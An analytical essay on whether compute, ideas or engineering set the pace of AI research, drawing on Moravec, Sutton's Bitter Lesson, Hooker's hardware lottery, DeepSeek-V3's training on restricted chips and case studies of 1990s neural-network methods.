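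MYCIN, a 1974 program for diagnosing blood infections, came out of that tradition. Its developers interviewed doctors and turned the answers into hundreds of rules. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) reports that MYCIN did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits, which were severe because it had no concept of a patient or of death. It also lacked whatever the doctors couldn't put into words, as Transformer points out, and a faster computer would have fixed neither problem.

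Moravec replied that this whole approach was a "giant mistake". He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of knowledge as well as a great deal of computing power. Hanson asked why collecting those terabytes should keep pace with hardware. Moravec never really answered, but the way language models learn is an answer of a kind. They pick up their knowledge from text during pre-training, and a model with more compute can absorb more of it. They also needed the text, which people had put online for other reasons, so Hanson was at least partly right.

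Hanson also asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing nearly everyone and giving supercomputers to the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Their workstations will be fast enough in year 20. If ten researchers share the whole hardware budget, theirs will be fast enough in year 14.

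Moravec's example assumes his conclusion, because it makes the date depend only on the speed of each researcher's machine. Even so, giving each researcher a hundred times the compute saves only about six years out of twenty. Moravec also doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, since many discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

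Hanson replied that the example needed a production function, such as the CES function above, to describe how discoveries depend on both people and machines. He noted that if extra workers never got in each other's way (λ = 1), the best plan would be to stop all research until the day hardware became cheap enough, and then hire millions of people.

Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, and that a company that gave its researchers more computing power would speed up their work by less than the increase in power. But he still thought that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

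### Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*

Rich Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning in the 1980s, drew a similar conclusion from seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But not long after a typical project ends, far more compute is available, and the built-in knowledge often makes that compute harder to use. A general method that improves with compute then overtakes the specialised one.

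He gives four examples:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov.
- In Go, they spent years trying to avoid search. Programs succeeded about twenty years later than in chess, with large-scale search and with learning by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s set programs based on words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract against statistical methods that did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later moved further in the same direction.
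- In computer vision, researchers used to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Neural networks now do better with much less built in.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build methods of discovery into their systems instead of their own discoveries. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use any amount of compute.

The main objection is that the winning methods were ideas too. Researchers had to invent the statistical models of speech and the training methods for deep networks. Sutton says that vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. This builds in the human knowledge that a cat in the corner of a photograph looks much like a cat in the middle. He also says that the human-knowledge approach lost once massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding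 that means might have taken decades of research.

Sutton's supporters can reply that the ideas came long before the success. Deep Blue's 256 chess chips were built on the same principle as those of Belle, a chess computer from the 1970s. Learning to judge positions is an even older idea, since Arthur Samuel's checkers program, running on an IBM 704, adjusted its own scoring of the board in 1958. On this account, the ideas were necessary, but the available compute determined when they would work.

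That reply works well for chess but less well for Go. The programs that won at Go needed deep networks to judge positions, and running a 1958 scoring method on a faster machine wouldn't have turned it into a deep network. Methods and hardware both improved in the twenty years between the chess and Go victories, so the delay can't show which had been the bottleneck for Go.

*The Bitter Lesson* is mainly advice about which ideas to pursue. It supports the stronger claim, that compute sets the pace, only if suitable ideas appear soon after the hardware can run them. Sutskever seemed to believe something like this in 2023, when he guessed that deep learning would have been delayed by only about a year without its pioneers.

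McCarthy, by contrast, thought that when a program needs a huge amount of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand the problem. In his view, chess programs used computation as a substitute for understanding, and would need far less computation once researchers understood more. He called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and blamed it on their failure to divide a position into parts, as people do. Sutton's account of how Go programs improved doesn't fit that explanation very well. McCarthy could still be right that a method needing far less computation exists, but researchers built a good Go program without finding it.

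### What researchers say more compute would buy

In a March 2024 interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, guessed that the Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Patel called that an elasticity of 0.5, but it is about 0.7.

The benefit of further increases in compute depends on σ. Suppose effort and speed rise together (λ = 1) and the number of researchers stays fixed. If σ is 1, another tenfold increase in compute would multiply speed by five again, to 25 times the original. If σ is 0.5, it would raise speed only from 5 to 8.3 times the original, and no amount of compute could raise it past 9 times. In the second case, compute would have been the bottleneck when Douglas spoke, but researchers would be the bottleneck after the first tenfold increase. The world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, and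 at that rate a tenfold increase takes about two years. His estimate may therefore be a poor guide to Gemini today, especially since the models that researchers want to test have also grown.

Douglas disagreed with Sutskever about how many ideas there are. He said researchers have long lists of ideas they want to try, and the difficulty is choosing between them on poor evidence. In the notation used earlier, he thought n was large, so n × c could exceed C even if each test needed little compute. He also named taste as a limit alongside compute. As evidence that engineering work was less of a constraint, he pointed out that Google had about 180,000 employees and the Gemini programme couldn't easily absorb more of them. But he called this a complex organisational problem, so the difficulty of adding people could equally mean that large teams are hard to run.

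Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said in the same interview that his team badly needed engineers. His team studied what happens inside existing models, so the bottleneck may depend on the kind of research, even at well-funded companies.

More recently, Anthropic said in its 2026 IPO filing that customers want more compute than it has. This claim is more credible than a remark on a podcast, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But it is also convenient for a company selling shares, because it implies strong demand and a use for investors' money. Douglas also had an interest in saying compute was scarce, since research teams inside Google compete for the same processors.

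### Scarcity in Chinese laboratories

Chinese AI companies work under United States restrictions on the export of advanced chips. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude. He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, whereas for his team "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

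Lin also described how a shortage of compute changes the experiments researchers run. In 2023 his team didn't have enough compute to run every test on a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so it used one with 1.8 billion. A colleague persuaded him to release the smaller model, arguing that many students had too little compute to experiment on the larger one and that the smaller one would let them graduate on time.

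When asked, Lin put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years below 20%, according to Business Today (2026). The low estimate seems sincere, because it hardly helps sales to say that your company will probably stay behind. Lin still had reasons to stress a shortage of chips, since it is a good excuse for trailing and helps make the case for a larger share of Alibaba's processors.

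If Douglas's elasticity of 0.7 applied to Chinese laboratories, ten to a hundred times less compute would make their research five to 25 times slower. Their models haven't fallen nearly that far behind. At the same summit, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, suggested this was because Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months, using few processors, once somebody has shown that it works. Copying skips most of the failed experiments. A follower can keep up with little compute even if the leader needed a lot, so the small gap between their models is poor evidence that compute doesn't matter.

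Yao listed chipmaking machines as one constraint, but said the core issue might be whether China could lead a new approach. He thought too few people there took on risky problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution is possible. Lin himself wondered whether wealth helps, since rich laboratories waste processors on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to make their software and hardware work well together.

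### Spending plans as evidence

Companies' budgets are stronger evidence than their employees' guesses, if the money is committed. Douglas mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was trying to raise $7 trillion for chips. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or 0.7% of that. The two sums cover different periods and purposes, but the difference is a good reason to rely on committed spending rather than ambitions.

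Even a firm commitment to add processors can overstate the growth in research compute if most of them go to serving users. Suppose a company doubles its compute from 100 units to 200, and serving grows from 30 units to 120. Research compute then rises from 70 units to 80, an increase of about 14%. Lin's complaint about delivery suggests that serving can take up most of a laboratory's compute.

Research and development will get more than the $5 billion it had in 2024 unless serving takes at least 90% of OpenAI's $50 billion total. If serving takes half, research and development gets $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024. OpenAI evidently expects a lot more compute to be worth the price, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has run out of things to test. However, it may also be buying processors because it can't buy ideas.

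### What would happen if compute were the limit

If this view is right, a laboratory whose research compute grows faster than that of rivals with similarly good staff should make more discoveries. The prediction has to be about discoveries rather than the quality of released models, because a company can also improve its models by copying others or paying for a larger final training run. Sutskever partly agrees with this view. He told Patel that when every company works within the same approach, compute becomes one of the big differentiators.

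Universities may provide a test of whether compute sets the pace. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, said at the Beijing summit that companies had recently had about ten thousand GPUs when a university had one or none. He thought the gap had since shrunk to perhaps tenfold, and that academics were starting to work on new model designs. If he is right about the gap, and a shortage of compute was what held universities back, they should soon produce more of the methods that large companies adopt. If they don't, the shortage was probably not their main problem.

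Giving Chinese laboratories more chips would test Lin's explanation against Yao's. If compute was the bottleneck, Lin's old team should start producing methods that American companies copy once it has ten times as much research compute. If the problem was mainly a reluctance to take risks, the team would probably use the extra compute to train larger versions of what already works.

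## The case that engineering decides which ideas succeed

Lin wondered whether a shortage of chips helps a laboratory by forcing it to make its software and hardware work well together. A stronger claim is that this kind of work limits progress more than ideas or chips do. On this view, promising ideas are common and anyone with enough money can rent processors, but few teams can make a new method run properly at a large scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between people mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it stands to gain if research consists largely of such work.

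Poor engineering also makes a failed test weaker evidence against an idea. Suppose 10 of every 100 ideas are good, and bad ideas never appear to work. A careful team gets a good idea working nine times in ten, so it finds nine. A sloppy team using the same compute succeeds three times in ten, so it finds three. Of the 97 ideas the sloppy team discards, seven are good, so a failed test lowers the chance that an idea is good only from 10% to about 7%. For the careful team, a failed test lowers it to about 1%.

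### How a good idea can fail a test

Training a neural network requires the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Researchers used to derive the gradient formulas by hand for each new kind of layer. A wrong sign might not crash the program. The other layers could partly adapt, so the network would still learn a little, and the researcher might conclude that the new layer was mediocre. Modern libraries use automatic differentiation to derive the gradient from the rest of the program.

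Good software libraries for neural networks came late. According to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog until the mid-1990s. Both suited programs built from logical rules but were awkward for neural networks, so most neural network researchers used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker says that better tools began to appear only in the 2000s, with the libraries LUSH and Torch.

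Even a correct program can be slow if it doesn't suit the processor. Unstructured pruning, for example, deletes individual connections scattered around a network. Deleting 90% of them should cut the arithmetic tenfold, but GPU routines usually multiply whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros left by the deleted connections, so the pruned network may run no faster.

Large models have to be spread over many processors, which must exchange results. A method that halves the arithmetic but requires much more communication between processors may be no faster than the method it replaces.

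Rounding can ruin a method as well. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits starts at 1,000 and adds 1 a thousand times, it ends at 1,000, because it rounds 1,001 back down each time. Training involves enormous numbers of small additions, so a sound method can fail because the computer rounds them away.

Problems with the data are easy to mistake for problems with the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For V3, a language model released in December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek started merging some punctuation and line breaks into single tokens. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) warns that this can bias a model when a multi-line prompt lacks a final line break, as test prompts sometimes do. DeepSeek randomly split some of the merged tokens during training to reduce the bias. A team that missed the problem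 might have seen poor test scores and blamed the architecture.

Finally, most methods have settings that need tuning. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts. Routers tend to overuse some experts, so designers usually add a penalty for uneven use. If the penalty is too small, the imbalance remains, and if it is too large, the model gets worse. Somebody who tried only one bad value could easily conclude that mixtures of experts don't work.

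### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that the available hardware and software can determine whether a line of research succeeds. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits those tools, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main historical example is neural networks, which ran badly on ordinary processors until researchers started using chips made for video games.

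Sara Hooker, who wrote "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), thinks specialised AI chips make it harder for ideas that don't suit existing hardware to succeed. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on the operations that commercially successful models already use, especially multiplying large matrices.

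"The Hardware Lottery" gives capsule networks as an example of an idea that may have failed because it didn't suit the available hardware and software. Researchers proposed capsule networks in 2017 because convolutional networks are good at detecting parts of an object but poor at keeping track of how the parts fit together. A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular part is present, and its direction represents properties such as the part's angle. A "squashing" step keeps the length below 1. Each capsule then predicts the output of the capsules in the next layer, which represent larger objects. If the capsules for an eye and a mouth predict a face in the same position, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule. This process, called routing by agreement, repeats a few times for every image.

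A capsule network's calculations run reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but Hooker reports that performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and Google's AI chips. She takes the example from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), in which Barham and Isard blame the software as well as the chips. Libraries get their speed from large, inflexible routines that programmers have optimised for common operations, and a capsule network needs many small operations that don't match those routines. Barham and Isard argue that researchers are discouraged from trying unusual ideas because it is so hard to make them run fast enough.

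Slow training could make capsule networks look like a weak idea. If a capsule network took ten times as long to train as a convolutional network, a team with a fixed budget could try only a tenth as many settings. The team would then be comparing a barely tuned network with a design that people had spent years tuning. But this doesn't show that capsule networks would have performed better than convolutional networks with better code. Hooker takes no position on that, and admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

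One reply is that good ideas eventually get the tools they need. Hooker herself expected the next few generations of chips or specialised code to support pruning, and some suitable designs were already on sale in 2020. Researchers can also speed this up. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing software for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is common, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make it.

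This reply works best for ideas that make existing products cheaper, as pruning does. Engineering may hold up an idea with no commercial use yet for decades, even if the idea eventually succeeds. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that something similar could now happen to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Chips optimised for Transformers might keep researchers from finding out whether this method is better.

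A deeper objection is that suiting the hardware is a real advantage, so calling it luck is misleading. Vaswani and colleagues presented easy parallel training as one of the Transformer's strengths. If the aim is to get the best model out of existing machines, a method that uses them well is better. Hooker's argument is stronger over longer periods, because today's successful methods influence the design of the next machines.

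### DeepSeek-V3 on restricted chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with export rules. The H800 does arithmetic for AI work about as fast as the H100, but Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the links between GPUs in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

Slow links are especially bad for a mixture of experts. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, which DeepSeek spread over eight machines, as well as to one expert that every token uses. Sending the data took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in several ways:

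- They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds batches of data through the model from both ends. While a GPU computes on one batch, it can send or receive data for another.
- They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU to move data. This gave up 15% of the units to keep the rest from waiting.
- They allowed each token to go to at most four of the eight machines. A token crosses the slower network between machines once for each machine, and the faster internal links then copy it to the right GPUs.

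If computation and communication take equally long, hiding all the communication halves the training time. DeepSeek-AI says that DualPipe came close.

The engineers also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit ones. But the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It also gave small groups of numbers their own scale, so that one very large value wouldn't force the computer to round all the others to zero. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit version. Training became unstable, however, when the engineers grouped the numbers passing between layers in square blocks, as they did for the model's parameters.

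Training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, and the main run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged about 390 trillion operations per second. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, that is 39% of its 16-bit peak and about 20% of its 8-bit peak, which means even this unusually well-engineered run left most of the rated speed unused.

Not all of V3's gains came from engineering, however.

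| Change in DeepSeek-V3 | Kind | Effect DeepSeek reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Idea | 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B and 394 billion for Qwen 72B |
| Latent attention, which compresses the model's stored record of earlier tokens | Idea | 70 kilobytes of memory per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Predicting an extra token at each step | Idea | Text generation 1.8 times as fast |
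| Balancing experts mostly without a penalty | Idea | Better performance than with penalties alone |
| DualPipe and communication code | Mostly engineering | Nearly all communication hidden behind computation |
| 8-bit training | Mostly engineering | Up to twice the arithmetic speed |

The idea behind the balancing method is small enough to state in one sentence. After each training step, the program slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. This removed most of the need for the penalty that was so hard to tune.

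V3 needed about a tenth of the arithmetic of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, but more than 60% of that of the smaller Qwen model. According to DeepSeek, V3 outperformed both. The saving from the mixture of experts therefore depends a lot on which model V3 is compared with. It also depended on the engineering, because without DualPipe the run might have taken almost twice as long, reducing a tenfold saving to about fivefold. Researchers were using mixtures of experts in language models by 2017, so DeepSeek's success with an old idea is fairly good evidence for the engineering view. The other ideas in the table were newer, and several came from DeepSeek itself.

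DeepSeek also gave up one idea because of its hardware. Zhao and colleagues tested LogFMT, a number format that stores logarithms. In models with about 7 billion parameters, an 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than the usual 8-bit formats. But converting numbers to and from LogFMT on existing GPUs could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek didn't use it. This is a clearer case of a hardware lottery than capsule networks, because LogFMT had already done well on accuracy. Nvidia's next generation of chips supports small groups of numbers that each have their own scale, much like the scheme DeepSeek had to program itself, but LogFMT still lacks hardware support.

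DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. This excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If V3's share was in that range, the total compute cost would be $25–58 million. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI's shares cover a company's spending over a period instead of on a single model. The $5.576 million also excludes salaries, including those of the people who wrote DualPipe.

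### Where researchers' time goes

David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). All eight said engineering and debugging were important and took a lot of time. Six stressed that choosing hypotheses and planning were vital, but their descriptions suggested that this took less time. One said a fairly complex training method would probably need five rounds of debugging.

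For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen also asked AI researchers how much time they would save if AI could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one part of a model and measuring the result. Their answers varied widely. One participant said 60% of their time, which would make them 2.5 times as fast if nothing else held them up. Another said only hours or days in a project lasting several months.

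The study had eight participants, some of whom Owen found through professional connections, so they can't represent the whole field. The two versions of the study also differ on senior researchers. The summary says engineering remained central to their work, while the full report says they spent less time on it as they moved into management. Three participants thought a lack of compute could limit the benefits of automation.

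The bigger problem is that the time researchers spend on engineering doesn't show whether engineering is scarcer than good ideas. A researcher might spend a week on an idea and six months building it, yet still gain more from a better idea than from a faster build. The time spent does show how much labour faster engineering could save. One participant also raised the problem from Sutskever's account of research taste: if an AI agent reports that a new architecture failed, it is hard to know whether the fault lies in the architecture or in the agent's code.

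Epoch AI has since divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are its own judgement and don't measure how researchers spend their time. Anthropic gives a more concrete example from 2026, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days. The work involved no new idea about machine learning, but research couldn't continue without it.

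### ChatGPT with hindsight

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that he thought a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He mentioned nanoGPT, a compact program one person wrote for training GPT-style models.

GPT-3 could plausibly have been trained on hardware from 2017. Its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. A thousand V100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced that year, could have done that in a little over three months at 30% of their peak speed. Better methods would have reduced the computation needed. A thousand GPUs is a lot for a few people, but a rich company could have provided them.

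Schulman's remark supports the ideas view more than the engineering view. If a few people could have done it, a large engineering workforce wasn't essential, and they lacked only the knowledge of what to build. But some of that knowledge was about engineering, such as which settings keep a large run stable, and learning it took a great deal of compute. Compute may therefore still have been the bottleneck on finding the recipe, even if there was enough to follow it.

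According to a daily.dev summary, Schulman also discussed a shift in the field's talent towards engineering. This fits the engineering view, but companies might equally hire more engineers because the method is settled and they mainly want to scale it up.

### If engineering becomes cheap

If engineering decides which ideas succeed, teams with similar ideas and similar chips will get very different results, and many abandoned ideas would work if somebody implemented them well. Both predictions should become easier to test as AI systems take over more of the coding.

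The view also predicts that research will speed up as coding takes less work. When Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its latest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and more output, like more lines of code, doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

Once engineering is no longer scarce, something else should become scarce instead. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and it expects people to become the bottleneck if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. People would also have to choose among many more possible experiments. So if engineering was the bottleneck in 2024, a shortage of compute or judgement in 2027 would be what this view predicts.

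Easier engineering should help unusual ideas most, because they have the fewest ready-made tools. If an AI system could write fast GPU code for capsule networks in an afternoon, their supporters could give them a fair test. But current systems may be better at writing the kinds of code most common in their training data, which could make mainstream ideas even easier to test while leaving unusual ones almost as hard to test as before. One of Owen's participants described working out the hidden design of a chip to write faster code for it, and little of that knowledge appears in published text.

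Researchers could directly test Hooker's claim that poor tools hid good ideas by taking a random sample of methods dropped in the 2010s, writing efficient code for each, and tuning them as thoroughly as the methods that beat them. If a good share now matched or beat the winners on the same hardware, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If nearly all failed again, better engineering would mostly have helped people reject bad ideas faster.

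## Whether the ideas of the 1990s failed for lack of compute

Sutskever and Moravec both think that slow computers held back good ideas in the 1990s. Computers are now fast enough to test this claim. Several neural-network methods that few people used in the 1990s became standard ten or twenty years later, and the original papers mostly report the data, the hardware and the training time. So for each method we can ask whether it lacked compute, data or another idea when it first appeared.

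The table covers four such methods, with two stages of the work on digits. The last column gives the date of a result on a large, realistic task that changed many researchers' minds. The choice of result is partly a matter of judgement.

| Method | Task and training data | Hardware and training time | Result at the time | Shown to work at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 1989 | 9,840 handwritten and printed digits | Sun SPARCstation 1, 3 days | 3.4% of test digits misread | 2012, photographs |
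| LeNet-5, 1998 | 60,000 handwritten digits | One 200 MHz processor, 2–3 days | 0.8% misread | 2012, photographs |
| LSTM, 1997 | Artificial sequences | Not reported | Remembered a symbol for 1,000 steps | 2014, translation |
| Neural speech recogniser, early 1990s | About 4,000 sentences read aloud | Purpose-built machine, about an hour per pass through the data | Modest gain over a leading recogniser | 2011, telephone conversations |
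| Neural language model, 2000–2003 | 14 million words of news | 40 processors, 3 weeks | 7% lower perplexity than the best rival | 2016, a billion words |

### Reading digits

In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train networks that read digits directly from images. The handwritten digits came from envelopes processed by the post office in Buffalo, New York. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the first version, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a successor. The successor learned small filters and applied each one across the whole image, so its 98,442 connections shared only 2,578 adjustable numbers.

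After three days of training, the model misread 3.4% of the test digits, which the group thought was about as good as any method then available. More compute would have done little to fix most of these errors. About half came from software that had separated the digits badly before the model processed them, and another quarter came from wrong labels.

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues trained a larger network, LeNet-5, on 60,000 digits. It misread 0.95% of the test digits, or 0.8% when they added randomly distorted copies of the training images. They write that in 1989 such a network would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, so they didn't consider one.

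A rough count supports them. Under the same assumptions as for ResNet, training the 1989 successor took about 1.7 × 10^11 operations. Training LeNet-5 took about 2.9 × 10^12, about 17 times as many, in roughly the same number of days. At the speed it reached in 1989, the SPARCstation would have needed seven weeks to train LeNet-5.

LeNet-5 worked, but so did rivals such as the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Ordinary SVMs misread only 1.1–1.4% of the test digits, with no built-in knowledge of images. LeCun and colleagues remark that an SVM would have done just as well if somebody had shuffled the pixels. An ordinary SVM needed about 35 times as much arithmetic as LeNet-5 to read a digit, and a modified version that matched LeNet-5's 0.8% error rate needed about twice as much as the ordinary one. But a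 researcher who cared mainly about accuracy had little reason to prefer the neural network. LeCun's group expected the network's advantage to grow with larger databases. If so, it was a scale-dependent improvement, one that looks less useful in a small test than it is.

This small demonstration did convince banks that neural networks could read cheques. Banks would pay for a cheque reader if it could read half of all cheques with under 1% errors and leave the rest to staff. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, a system built around LeNet-5 read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected the other 17%. Banks began using it in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques. The digit networks are therefore a counterexample to the claim that small demonstrations convinced nobody, though they left open whether the same method could recognise a dog in a photograph.

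### Recognising speech

Speech recognisers of the time used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of hidden states, each corresponding roughly to part of a sound. The recogniser scored how well each hundredth of a second of sound fitted each state. Most groups calculated these scores with Gaussian mixtures, which are combinations of bell curves. Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and their colleagues, many of them at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, used a neural network instead.

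The network took nine neighbouring slices of sound as input and estimated p(state | sound), the probability of each state given the sound. The Markov model requires p(sound | state), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(state | sound) divided by p(state), so the group divided the network's output by how common each state was.

Training was slow on a workstation, so ICSI built its own computer. The Ring Array Processor linked up to 40 signal-processing chips and could update about 100 million connections per second. A typical network had around 300,000 connections, and 4,000 sentences contain over a million slices of sound, so each pass through the data took about an hour on the full machine. Adding the network to one of the best recognisers of the day improved it, but not enough for most other groups to give up Gaussian mixtures.

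In 1999 Dan Ellis and Morgan tested the effect of more data and larger networks, using up to 74 hours of broadcast news. Accuracy kept improving when they increased both together, though the gains shrank for the largest systems. All their networks had a single hidden layer. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft used a GPU to train a network with seven hidden layers on about 300 hours of telephone conversations, and cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. Speech recognition researchers then switched quickly to deep networks.

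ICSI had far more compute than most speech groups, and its networks still didn't win. But a GPU from 2011 was several hundred times faster than ICSI's machine. The 2011 experiment used 75 times as much speech and a much larger network, so it would have been hopeless in 1992. It also changed the method, with more layers and a much finer division of speech into states. In a 2012 review, Geoffrey Hinton and speech researchers from several companies blamed both the hardware and the learning algorithms of the earlier period. I think the case supports the compute explanation fairly well, and that data was a second limit.

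### Remembering for a thousand steps

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own state back in at each step. For the network to learn that an item matters 100 steps later, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through all 100 steps, multiplying it by some factor at each. A factor of 0.9 leaves only 0.003% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow about 14,000-fold.

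In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed long short-term memory (LSTM) to solve the vanishing gradient problem. Its memory cell adds new input to its old value, so the error signal passing back along this path is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step. Learned gates control when the cell takes in new input and when the rest of the network can read its value.

They tested LSTM on artificial sequences. In one task, a sequence began with x or y, continued with the same 99 symbols every time, and ended with a repeat of the first symbol, which the network had to predict. LSTM learned this in all 18 trials, after about 5,000 sequences on average. Ordinary recurrent networks never learned it, even with millions of sequences. In a harder task with random symbols in the middle, LSTM learned dependencies spanning 1,000 steps after 49,000 sequences. That took roughly 2 × 10^12 operations,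 slightly less than training LeNet-5.

So there was enough compute in 1997 to show that the central idea worked. The tasks used to test such methods were a problem, however. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, found that earlier researchers had often promoted their methods with problems so easy that guessing the weights at random solved them faster. Success on artificial sequences was therefore not very impressive to an outsider, even when the new tasks were hard. LSTM did have some early users. *Long Short-Term Memory*, a set of undated lecture notes from Willamette University, mentions an attempt to use it to tell spoken languages apart by their rhythm and melody.

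The 1997 design was also incomplete. Its memory cell could not clear itself, so a long stream of input could fill it with old information. Felix Gers added a forget gate in 1999, according to Wikipedia's *Long short-term memory*, and most later LSTMs have one. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues found a way to train recurrent networks without first marking where each letter or sound begins. Neither this method nor the forget gate needed a huge computer, and in 2009 LSTMs won several handwriting competitions.

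In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained LSTMs to translate, using 12 million pairs of English and French sentences and running eight GPUs for about ten days. By a rough count, this took a million times as many operations as the 1,000-step task. Lack of compute therefore explains why good translation with LSTMs had to wait until the 2010s, but not why so few people took up LSTM in the late 1990s. Missing ideas and unconvincing tests explain that better.

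### Predicting words

Until the 2010s most language models were n-gram models, which count how often each word follows the two or three before it. They struggle with unfamiliar text because most sequences of even six words never appear in the training data. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave each word a list of learned numbers, so that words used in similar ways would get similar numbers. A network then used the numbers for the previous few words to predict the next one. If it had been trained on "the ferry left at noon", it could give a reasonable probability to "the train departed at midnight" even if that sentence wasn't in the training data.

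The experiments used two collections of text, the Brown corpus and news from the Associated Press. Slides on the paper from the University of Edinburgh list 800,000 training words for the Brown corpus and 14 million for the news. On the news text, the network combined with a three-word model reached a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for the best n-gram model. A perplexity of 109 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 109 equally likely words. The advantage was larger on the Brown corpus, where the perplexities were 252 and 312.

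This was a clear win, but it took an enormous amount of computation. The network had to compute a score for each of nearly 18,000 possible words every time it predicted one, and five passes through the news text took three weeks on 40 processors. An n-gram model only has to count word sequences, so it could use far more text. In 2007 Google built one from about two trillion words for its translation system, over 100,000 times as many as Bengio and colleagues had used for the news model. A company choosing a language model in those years could reasonably prefer an n-gram model.

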